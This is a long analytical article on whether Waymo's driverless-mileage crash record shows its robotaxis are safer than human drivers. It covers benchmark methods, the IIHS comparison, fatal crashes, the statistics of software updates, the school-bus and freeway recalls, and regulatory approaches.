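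Waymo estimates that, compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. These percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. All these figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

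### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars, and until mid-2025 this included even the slightest contact. Human drivers don't report most scraped bumpers to the police, so Waymo bases its main comparisons with human drivers on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which company and police records both cover better.

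To estimate the crash rate of human drivers, Waymo uses police crash records and official mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven relatively little. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. The rate per vehicle is the right one to compare with a Waymo that crashes after 100 miles.

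Waymo then weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 3.4 instead.

The last step corrects for crashes that the police never hear about. NHTSA estimates that these make up about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes by nearly half. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. If human drivers also fail to report some of those crashes, those benchmarks are too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

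The method can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. It also doesn't adjust for empty cars, in which nobody can be hurt. But airbags inflate in an empty Waymo too, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%. Those figures imply 58 crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. The city figures imply that two of Waymo's crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

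Three is a small number, so chance could have affected it a good deal. If a fleet would average μ serious crashes over this distance, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k as

e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

The 95% interval for Waymo's average runs from 0.62 to 8.8, or 1% to 15% of the human figure. A fleet with an average of 8.8 would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and a fleet with an average of 0.62 would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about two chances in 10²¹ of having three or fewer.

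The evidence is strong because human drivers would have had many serious crashes over the same distance. But in Atlanta, where Waymo also reports a 100% reduction, they would have had only about two, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

The count of three may be too low. Waymo includes a crash only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The Phoenix area had a fatal crash in Tempe in September 2025. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes another in Scottsdale in June 2026, when a speeding SUV hit a stationary Waymo and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's figures imply only one serious crash in the area, so they probably leave out one of these.

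*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's review of federal crash files, found four Waymo crashes labelled serious between June 2025 and July 2026, besides the fatal one. These labels come from Waymo's first reports, and police may have rated some of the injuries less severe. Even if the count were ten, Waymo's rate would be 83% below the human rate, and at least 68% below it at 95% confidence.

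There have been more cases since June. In July a car that had just struck a pedestrian in Los Angeles crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The Machine Record also reproduces Waymo's report of a September crash in Los Angeles, in which an SUV drove into a Waymo on the wrong side of the road, and has a similar report from Atlanta in October. At Waymo's recent pace, human drivers would have had about 15 serious crashes over the miles it drove from July to October, so three would still be a large reduction, though perhaps not 95%.

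### The insurers' institute counts again

The IIHS, an insurer-funded institute that crash-tests cars, published its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped about a quarter of these, mostly because the crash happened off public roads, a person was driving, or no crash had actually occurred.

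They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of those, in 49.957 million miles of driving.

Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The 95% interval is 60% to 75% lower. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher according to the study and 4% higher according to the institute's press release.

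The Austin result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. The confidence interval for two crashes is 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true crash rate could have been between an eighth of the human rate and nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

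Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos only 40% less often, a difference that chance could explain. Waymo's more recent figures show the same pattern. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end ones, which made up almost half of all their injury crashes.

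The 68% and Waymo's own 82% measure different things, so they don't conflict. Teoh and colleagues included crashes without injuries, and for injury crashes alone they found an 81% reduction. They judged for themselves which Waymo crashes a person would have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They also compared Waymo with human drivers across whole urban areas, without weighting by where the robotaxis drove.

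The table compares the two human benchmarks for injury crashes per million miles. The middle column removes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes so it can be compared with the IIHS figures.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

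Waymo's and the IIHS's benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which is good evidence that Waymo hasn't inflated its benchmarks there. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high, probably because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city. Waymo's figure is probably fairer, but the San Francisco result depends heavily on its location weighting.

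San Francisco also accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers. If Waymo's benchmark there were too high by the same factor for serious crashes, the expected total would fall to about 35. Three crashes would still be 91% fewer than that, and ten would be 71% fewer.

### Why the institute calls the data system inadequate

The IIHS study checks Waymo's method but relies on Waymo's data. Waymo supplied the mileage, which it publishes voluntarily, and companies wrote the crash descriptions. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

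NHTSA set up its crash reporting order mainly to find defects that might need a recall. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. One crash can appear in several reports, and companies may black out part or all of a description. The database doesn't distinguish between a remote worker who steers the car and one who only advises it. Its injury categories also differ from those the police use.

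Teoh and colleagues had to sort all this out by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. By the time their results for 2021 to 2024 came out, Waymo had driven more than five times the distance they studied. They want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation, and NHTSA to publish one reliable record per crash. The 2025 change in the reporting rules raised the threshold for minor damage, but it solves only part of the problem.

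### Deaths

Three fatal crashes had involved driverless Waymos by the end of August 2026, according to Reyes. The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. An empty Waymo was standing in traffic when a vehicle, itself hit by a car travelling at extreme speed, struck it from behind, a Waymo spokesperson told NBC Bay Area. One person died, in another car, and seven were injured. (In 2018 an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, but it had a human safety driver at the wheel.)

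The second was in Tempe on 14 September 2025. As Boing Boing (2025) reported, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the rider and drove away.

The third was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. An SUV doing about 35 mph struck a man in the road and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. According to Waymo, as reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), its car detected him from about 150 feet away and had slowed from 24 mph to 5 mph by the time he hit its left rear side.

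Nothing in these accounts suggests that a Waymo started the events that led to the deaths, although much of the detail comes from the company. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported on 16 November that one person had life-threatening injuries after a crash involving two of the company's cars, so there may now be a fourth death.

Waymo (2026) reported in June that its fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet passed 275 million miles in early July. The RAND calculation requires that distance without a death, but two people had already died in crashes involving Waymos. With three deaths, the same calculation requires about 710 million miles.

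This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because RAND's human rate is deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, while a count of Waymo's fatal crashes includes every death in those crashes, even when other vehicles were involved. The same mismatch arises when crashes are compared with crashed vehicles. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a better comparison. In the same urban areas, human-driven vehicles were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million vehicle miles. At that rate, human-driven vehicles would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

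Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes by the end of June. A fleet with the human rate would be expected to have six, and would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record suggests a lower rate of fatal crashes but falls just short of the usual 95% standard. Six may also be too high an estimate, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower roads are less deadly.

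Including August weakens the evidence, with three fatal crashes against about seven expected. On this basis, a fleet with three fatal crashes needs about 350 million miles to show that its rate is no higher than the human one, and a fleet with four needs about 415 million. At its June pace, Waymo would have reached 350 million miles in November and would reach 415 million around March 2027. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths separately, and includes them in its figures for serious crashes.

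### Does the record settle the question?

In January 2026, Bloomberg published *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* by the transport writer David Zipper. The magazine The Argument replied the same month with *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, whose author disclosed that her wife works for Google. She accuses Zipper of treating all robotaxis as one group, although cities decide about particular companies and Waymo has far more evidence than the others. She also says he compared deaths per mile for human drivers with fatal crashes per mile for Waymo, which made Waymo look worse.

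The Argument concedes that deaths are too rare to prove anything yet. But it says researchers routinely measure a more common outcome when the one they care about is rare. If Waymos hit fewer pedestrians, set off fewer airbags and seriously injure fewer people, it argues, they will very probably kill fewer people too.

That is a reasonable inference about the direction, but it doesn't justify applying the 95% to deaths. By the figures above, about one in ten serious crashes of human-driven vehicles would be fatal. Both of Waymo's fatal crashes before July meet its definition of a serious crash, so they probably account for two of its three serious crashes. With such small numbers, the higher share could be due to chance, or to comparing two different benchmarks. It could also mean that the serious crashes Waymo avoids are mostly the less deadly ones, while a speeding driver can still hit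 a robotaxi waiting at a light.

Zipper's article also quoted an expert, Henry Liu, who had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of autonomous vehicles' safety. Anyone can download Waymo's crash list, and The Argument reports that journalists at Understanding AI check it and have occasionally found errors. But until July, Waymo itself had done almost all of the comparisons with human drivers. The IIHS study has since answered much of Liu's objection for crashes up to 2024.

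Koopman has argued for dividing each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. The Argument quotes his total of 0.47 deaths for Waymo, with one-seventh of a death from San Francisco and one-third from Tempe. Waymo's total was still 0.47 at the end of June. Human drivers would have had about 3.4 deaths over the same distance at the national rate of 1.26 per 100 million miles. The Dallas crash would add another half to Waymo's total. This method removes the mismatch in Zipper's comparison, but a single two-car crash can still double the total.

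Koopman's wider objections don't depend on the arithmetic. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he complains that the industry claims success before it has statistical confidence about deaths. He also considers it unfair to compare a new robotaxi full of safety equipment with a population that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and 20-year-old cars.

The average driver, including drunk drivers, is the right baseline if robotaxis replace average driving. A city that could instead get people into newer cars or keep drunk drivers off the road would want a stricter one. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which injury claims for its cars were 92% lower than for all cars and 90% lower than for recent models, so newer equipment explains little of the gap. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody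 knows how many miles they drive. But even if they had only half as many serious crashes as the average driver, they would have had 29, compared with Waymo's 3.

Averages can also hide what Koopman calls risk hot spots, where harm falls on one group or results from one kind of mistake. In his deliberately extreme example, self-driving cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing. Waymo's data show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, which is evidence against a broad shift of risk to people outside the car, but they don't rule out narrower hot spots. Federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Driving past a stopped school bus appears in crash statistics only if someone gets hurt.

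On surface streets in these five areas, Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers, and the difference holds even under assumptions unfavorable to Waymo about both the crash count and the human benchmark. This result reflects the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars and Waymo's choice of where to drive. There is not yet enough data to reach a conclusion about deaths, and the record provides little evidence about freeways or new cities.

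### Companies that publish no mileage

None of this applies to other operators. Reyes counted 1,538 separate crashes of automated vehicles in NHTSA's current file, and Waymo's cars were involved in 1,273 of them. Waymo's large share may simply reflect how far its cars drive, so these counts alone don't show that it is the most dangerous company.

The same problem arises in Austin. Audacy reported that Tesla's robotaxi service had 15 incidents there after it began in June 2025, while Waymo had 60 over the same period. Tesla's incident rate would match Waymo's if its cars drove a quarter as far, but would be ten times as high if they drove a fortieth as far. Tesla had also blacked out the descriptions in its public reports, so outsiders couldn't tell which incidents were serious or how they began.

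Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate because they had no mileage data. Without mileage data, the public record can reveal a company's individual failures but can't show whether its cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

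### Supervised miles

Customers drive many miles with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software and similar driver-assistance systems, but the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The crash record of those miles therefore reflects the combined performance of the driver and the software. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles the software makes an error that would cause a crash, and the driver corrects 99 of every 100 such errors. The car would then crash once every million miles. With nobody in the driver's seat, it would crash a hundred times as often.

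A human supervisor can also make the record worse. IIHS notes that supervising is monotonous, so people's attention fades. NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which supplies robotaxis for Uber, after 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas. The Dallas Observer reported that a person was monitoring the system during all of them. Supervision failed to prevent those crashes, but the count doesn't show how many others it prevented.

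Drivers also choose when to switch an assistance system on, and may turn it off where they expect trouble. A fleet's supervised miles can therefore leave out some of the hardest driving, which a robotaxi has to handle whenever a passenger's route includes it. Waymo publishes mileage only for driving with no human at the wheel. Teoh and colleagues judged 89 Waymo crashes reportable and excluded the 25 that happened under supervision from the crash rate.

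## What part can mileage play in the safety argument for software that keeps changing?

Waymo's cars drove their 271.3 million driverless miles with many versions of the software and in a growing number of places. In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND calculation in December 2025, Koopman listed such changes among the reasons to doubt these records, since each software update, perhaps weekly, and each change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. A crash record describes how past versions drove, and whether it also predicts how the current one will drive depends on what the developers changed.

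Strigini replied that the assumption of no change is normally wrong but still useful, because it describes the best case for the company, in which every mile counts. If a company with 20 million clean miles claims a lower death rate than human drivers, it would need 275 million by the RAND formula, even if its software had never changed. Updates can only make the old miles less relevant. The calculation can therefore expose an excessive claim, but 275 million clean miles driven with forty versions of the software would not be enough to show that the fortieth is safe.

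### Carrying old miles over to a new version

An assessor who wants to count the old version's miles needs a reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues added this belief to CBI, the method that combines limited prior confidence with test results and gives the least favourable conclusion. Version A has driven n_A miles without a death, and its replacement, version B, has driven n_B. The assessor has confidence θ that A's death rate meets a target ε, and confidence φ that B's death rate is no higher than A's, and wants to claim that B's rate is at most p.

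Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favourable prior has only three possibilities, provided that φ is greater than 1 − θ. With probability φ + θ − 1, both versions only just meet the target. With probability 1 − θ, both have a death rate of p and so sit at the edge of failing the claim. With probability 1 − φ, version A was almost perfect and the update raised the death rate to p. The assessor's confidence in version B is then very nearly

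G / [G + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n_A + n_B) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^(n_B)],

where G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B).

Version A's miles, n_A, do not appear in the last term. An almost perfect version A would have driven any distance without a death, so only version B's own miles, not A's clean record, are evidence against a harmful update.

In the earlier example, an assessor who was 90% sure that a car met its target needed 69 million clean miles to be 95% sure that it was as safe as human drivers. Suppose the developers then update the car's software to version B. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the whole record counts for version B, which needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, confidence in version B starts at 94%, and it takes 19 million clean miles to return to 95%. If the assessor is 80% sure, confidence starts at 74%, and it takes about 177 million clean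 miles by the formula (Zhao and colleagues give about 170 million).

That last figure is higher than the 69 million that a brand-new car with the same 90% initial confidence would need, because the assessor's 90% applied to version A. The assessor has said only that version B is probably no worse, which is a weaker place to start.

More miles on version A raise confidence in version B only up to a point. As n_A grows, the probability that both versions were bad falls towards zero, but the probability that the update is harmful does not. Without new driving, confidence in version B therefore cannot rise above (φ + θ − 1)/θ. With φ at 80%, that limit is 78%, however far version A drove. To reach 95% on old miles alone, the assessor has to be at least 95.5% sure that the update is harmless.

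Frequent updates make this harder. At its June pace of 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would take nearly five weeks to drive 19 million miles, and a company that updates weekly would have replaced the software several times by then. Doubts also add up. If each of 52 weekly updates has an independent 99% chance of being harmless, the chance that all of them are is only 59%. (The formula could not be applied to Waymo as it stands, since it assumes a record without deaths.)

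The same formula covers a move to a new city, with φ as the confidence that the car will be no more dangerous there. For a software update, φ has to come from evidence about the update, such as regression tests and how often the company's earlier updates made something worse. Researchers have since tried to draw stronger conclusions from miles driven before a change. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on changes the assessor has reason to consider improvements, and on assessors with some confidence that the software has no faults.

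An assessor also has to know which version drove which miles. Salako and Muhammad suggest that companies label each logged decision with the software version and the conditions, so that an analyst can select, for example, daytime driving on dry urban roads at 10 to 15 metres per second with version 5.2. Miles selected this way are more relevant to the current car, but there are far fewer of them than in the full record.

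### Letting a small deployment earn a larger one

A company can also build up evidence in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method that Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving cars. The company starts with a small deployment, uses CBI to calculate a lower limit on the chance that a further stretch of driving will be free of failures, and expands only as far as that limit allows. Each stage without failures raises the limit for the next.

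A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car has no fault that could kill anyone, and has no idea how bad the car is otherwise. Let x be its death rate per mile if it does have such a fault. After n clean miles, the chance of driving m more without a death is at least the smallest value, over all x, of

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^(n + m)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^n].

When the distance still to be driven (m) equals the distance already driven (n), the chance of completing it without a death is at least 97.4%, whatever the distance. An observer with no initial opinion would give the car only an even chance. After a first million miles without a death, the fleet could drive another million, then two million, then four million, with at most a 2.6% risk of a death at each stage. If the next stage were instead ten times the distance driven so far, the risk could be as high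 as 7.3%. The first million miles have no earlier driving to support them, so their risk could be as high as 10%.

If the assessor's 90% is justified, this plan limits the harm, because a very dangerous car will probably show problems while the fleet is small. The plan also depends on the same car driving in the same conditions throughout. But an expansion usually brings new streets, and an update between two stages weakens the evidence from earlier stages.

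A small rollout stage also won't reveal a fault if the situation that triggers it doesn't come up, or if nobody notices. Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 reached most of the fleet only in mid-September. The first failure the company later traced to that release happened on 22 September.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator, explains why. Waymo's engineers had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus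 as blocking it, and the car moved out of the way.

The feature for priority vehicles was older, but the fault appeared only with the new release. Koopman had this situation in mind when he wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that, if the failures were new, the earlier miles were for different software and had not predicted how the new software would behave around school buses. Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a driver by January 2025, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, but none of those miles could have revealed this fault. The surroundings also changed, because Austin's schools reopened on 19 August, the day before the release date, and the cars would have met few school buses over the summer.

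Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix for a fault that led its cars to pass school buses illegally, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers.

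Austin's school district disagreed. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. But those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because the district's videos ran only to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo was still updating its cars then.

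Violations after 17 November are better evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists cases on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Early in December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, where the company tested two cars for four hours. School Transportation News's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* cites a district official who said two or three more violations followed, so the staged tests had not settled whether the cars would stop for school buses either.

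The January case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. Correcting the software's rule about blocking buses could not have prevented this, because the mistake came from remote assistance.

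In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query does not establish that the fix was inadequate, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

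This fault didn't show up in Waymo's crash totals because it caused no crashes. Even a deadly fault can stay out of crash totals for a long time. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured someone, the 12 passes that led to citations would have had about a 1.2% chance of causing at least one injury. Video revealed the fault. NHTSA opened its first investigation after media reports, and in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) it used mileage to infer that the filmed incident was probably not the only one, since Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week. Cameras that the school district had installed on its 519 buses then captured most of the known cases in Austin.

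The totals show that the fault had not led to a wave of injuries, but it is less clear how Waymo compares with human drivers around school buses. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so drivers would have made about 3,500 by mid-January, halfway through the school year. Waymo's cars had made 24. They did as well as other drivers only if they made up at least one in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, which contradicts Waymo's claim. Mileage cannot settle the disagreement, because the comparison depends on how many stopped buses each group encountered.

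### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's second case began on 11 April 2026, when one of its cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and entered a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June decided to issue a recall, as it told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

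The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Some cars had failed to recognise a construction zone, while others had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight and slows down when it detects a possible one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Unlike the school-bus fault, this one did not arrive with a particular release. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been there for years. The cars probably began to meet the situation more often. Koopman's point about surroundings applies here, because millions of miles on city streets are little evidence of how the software handles cones on a freeway.

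Skeptic reports that the 13 entries caused no crashes or injuries. Even if they had, they would have been hard to detect in Waymo's crash comparison, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways and Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match the way police records count vehicles. If a truck had swerved to avoid a Waymo in a closed lane and hit a barrier, the comparison would not have included the crash.

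The problem has apparently returned. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo issued another recall in November after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final fix at that point and was keeping its cars off freeways.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers also pass school buses and drive into roadworks by mistake, far more often in total than robotaxis do. But one driver's mistakes are mostly independent of another's, and a driver who gets a ticket can learn from it. In Austin, about 98% of the people cited for passing a school bus in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault in one is usually a fault in all of them until the company fixes it.

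When a software release can put the same fault in every car, the sample size for that risk is the number of releases. Imagine 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses a day. If human drivers independently fail in 1% of them, there will be about ten illegal passes a day, and a week of counting is enough to measure the problem. Now suppose a fleet handles all the encounters, and each release has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every car fail. The long-run average is also ten a day, but 99 releases in 100 produce no failures, and the other produces 1,000 a day until someone stops it. A record that covers 50 releases has a 61% chance of including no bad one, however many miles the fleet drove with each.

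Shared faults also cause failures to cluster. Twelve of the 13 freeway entries happened on two days. If the entries had been independent and equally likely on each of the 38 days from the first to the last, the chance of seven on any given day would have been less than one in ten million. Waymo's published confidence intervals for its crash rates assume independent events. That is reasonable for crashes in which other drivers hit its cars, but the intervals do not allow for a new fault that affects many cars at once.

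Skeptic argues the opposite, that shared software is an advantage because a properly tested update can correct thousands of cars at once, while a human driver may or may not learn. Updates can spread both corrections and faults. The update that corrected the rule about blocking buses reached the whole fleet in 12 days, but an earlier update had introduced the fault. In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall because on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The benefit of a fleet-wide correction depends on how reliably the company can tell that it works and breaks nothing else.

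### What a safety case contains

A safety case organises this kind of evidence. It starts with a claim, such as that a certain version of the software is acceptably safe for driverless taxi rides in Austin. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones that together support it, each backed by evidence, and the case states its assumptions. Supporters of an approach called Assurance 2.0 also want the case to list defeaters, which are specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, and to grow continuously as the system changes.

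For school buses, one of the smaller claims might be that the car stays stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm. The evidence could include simulations, tests with real buses, and the share of real encounters in which the car waited. One assumption would be that remote workers answer correctly when the car asks for help. One defeater would be that a change to prediction might make the car misjudge whether it is blocking the bus. With this list, engineers preparing the August release could have seen that a change to prediction affected the school-bus claim and that they had to test it again. A safety case helps in this way only if somebody thinks of the defeater beforehand.

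Salako and Muhammad summarise what each of the several standards guiding the work covers. ISO 26262, the basic safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, such as a computer crash. Developers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how easily a driver can control it. The rating determines how strictly they have to work.

When a Waymo drove past a bus, nothing malfunctioned in that sense. The software did what its training and rules led it to do, but this was inadequate for the situation. ISO 21448 covers such cases as functional insufficiencies. It requires an argument that the risk from them is not unreasonable, supported by measures in design and testing and by further work once vehicles are in service. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to parts of the vehicle that use artificial intelligence and gives guidance on how to argue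 that those parts are safe. ANSI/UL 4600 concerns the decision to deploy and provides a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims about an autonomous system.

These standards concern the quality of an argument, so a company can follow them and still reach a wrong conclusion. Mileage has the advantage that outsiders can check a crash rate against public reports, whereas a safety case may run to many documents that only the company and its auditors see.

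Waymo says that it judges whether its software is ready through its safety case, and describes the crash data from its road mileage as "retrospective validation" of its performance. This makes sense because Waymo keeps updating the software and has to decide whether each release is ready before it has driven any public miles without a driver. The crash record can only confirm or contradict that decision afterwards.

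### What regulators ask for

A long clean driving record does not by itself earn approval under the European or UN rules. The European Commission prescribes physical and road tests, but authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety management, and the manufacturer has to report on its vehicles in service. The new UN rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests, whereas France has proposed a small fixed test.

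Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the level of safety by comparison with careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than the average driver used in Waymo's benchmarks, and nobody has a reliable crash rate for such drivers.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. California also requires permits in stages, for testing with a human supervisor, testing without one, and public service. These stages roughly resemble confidence bootstrapping, but they don't include a calculated limit on how fast a fleet may grow.

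Koopman would like NHTSA to add standard tests of whether cars obey high-risk traffic rules, covering school buses, red lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He doesn't think passing them would prove a car safe. They would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall when a car that had passed broke the same rule in traffic. Companies would soon adapt to a test that never changed, but it would still be useful as a minimum, much as a crash test is useful for the corner of the car it hits.

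### Should mileage be the main argument?

The best reason to rely on mileage is that it measures what people care about. A crash count includes failures that no engineer thought to test, mistakes by remote staff and the reactions of other drivers. Skeptic argues that vivid incidents distort people's judgement, and that the software should be compared with human drivers, who kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. A reader who commented on Koopman's post asked whether worse behaviour in a few rare situations isn't worth accepting if far fewer people die overall.

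Mileage can remain useful evidence through updates, because a record that spans many releases reflects the company's way of developing and checking software, which changes more slowly than the software does. If 50 releases in a row have not raised the crash rate, an observer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of releases do, provided that future releases resemble the earlier ones. Treating Waymo's record as evidence about its process is probably the soundest way to use it as a forecast. The record supports the claim that the next version will very likely have a low injury rate too, but not that it will be free of serious new faults, because the August 2025 release had one that didn't show up in the injury figures.

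Koopman objects to judging safety by any single number, however good. He borrows an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed that decision-makers set a threshold for each requirement and look for a solution that meets them all. One threshold would be a crash rate no worse than that of comparable human-driven cars. Others would require that the cars drive defensively, obey traffic law unless they have a good reason not to, shift no substantial risk onto a particular group and have no unresolved defect that would justify a recall. Doing better than required on one would not make up for failing another, so a low crash rate would not excuse driving past stopped school buses.

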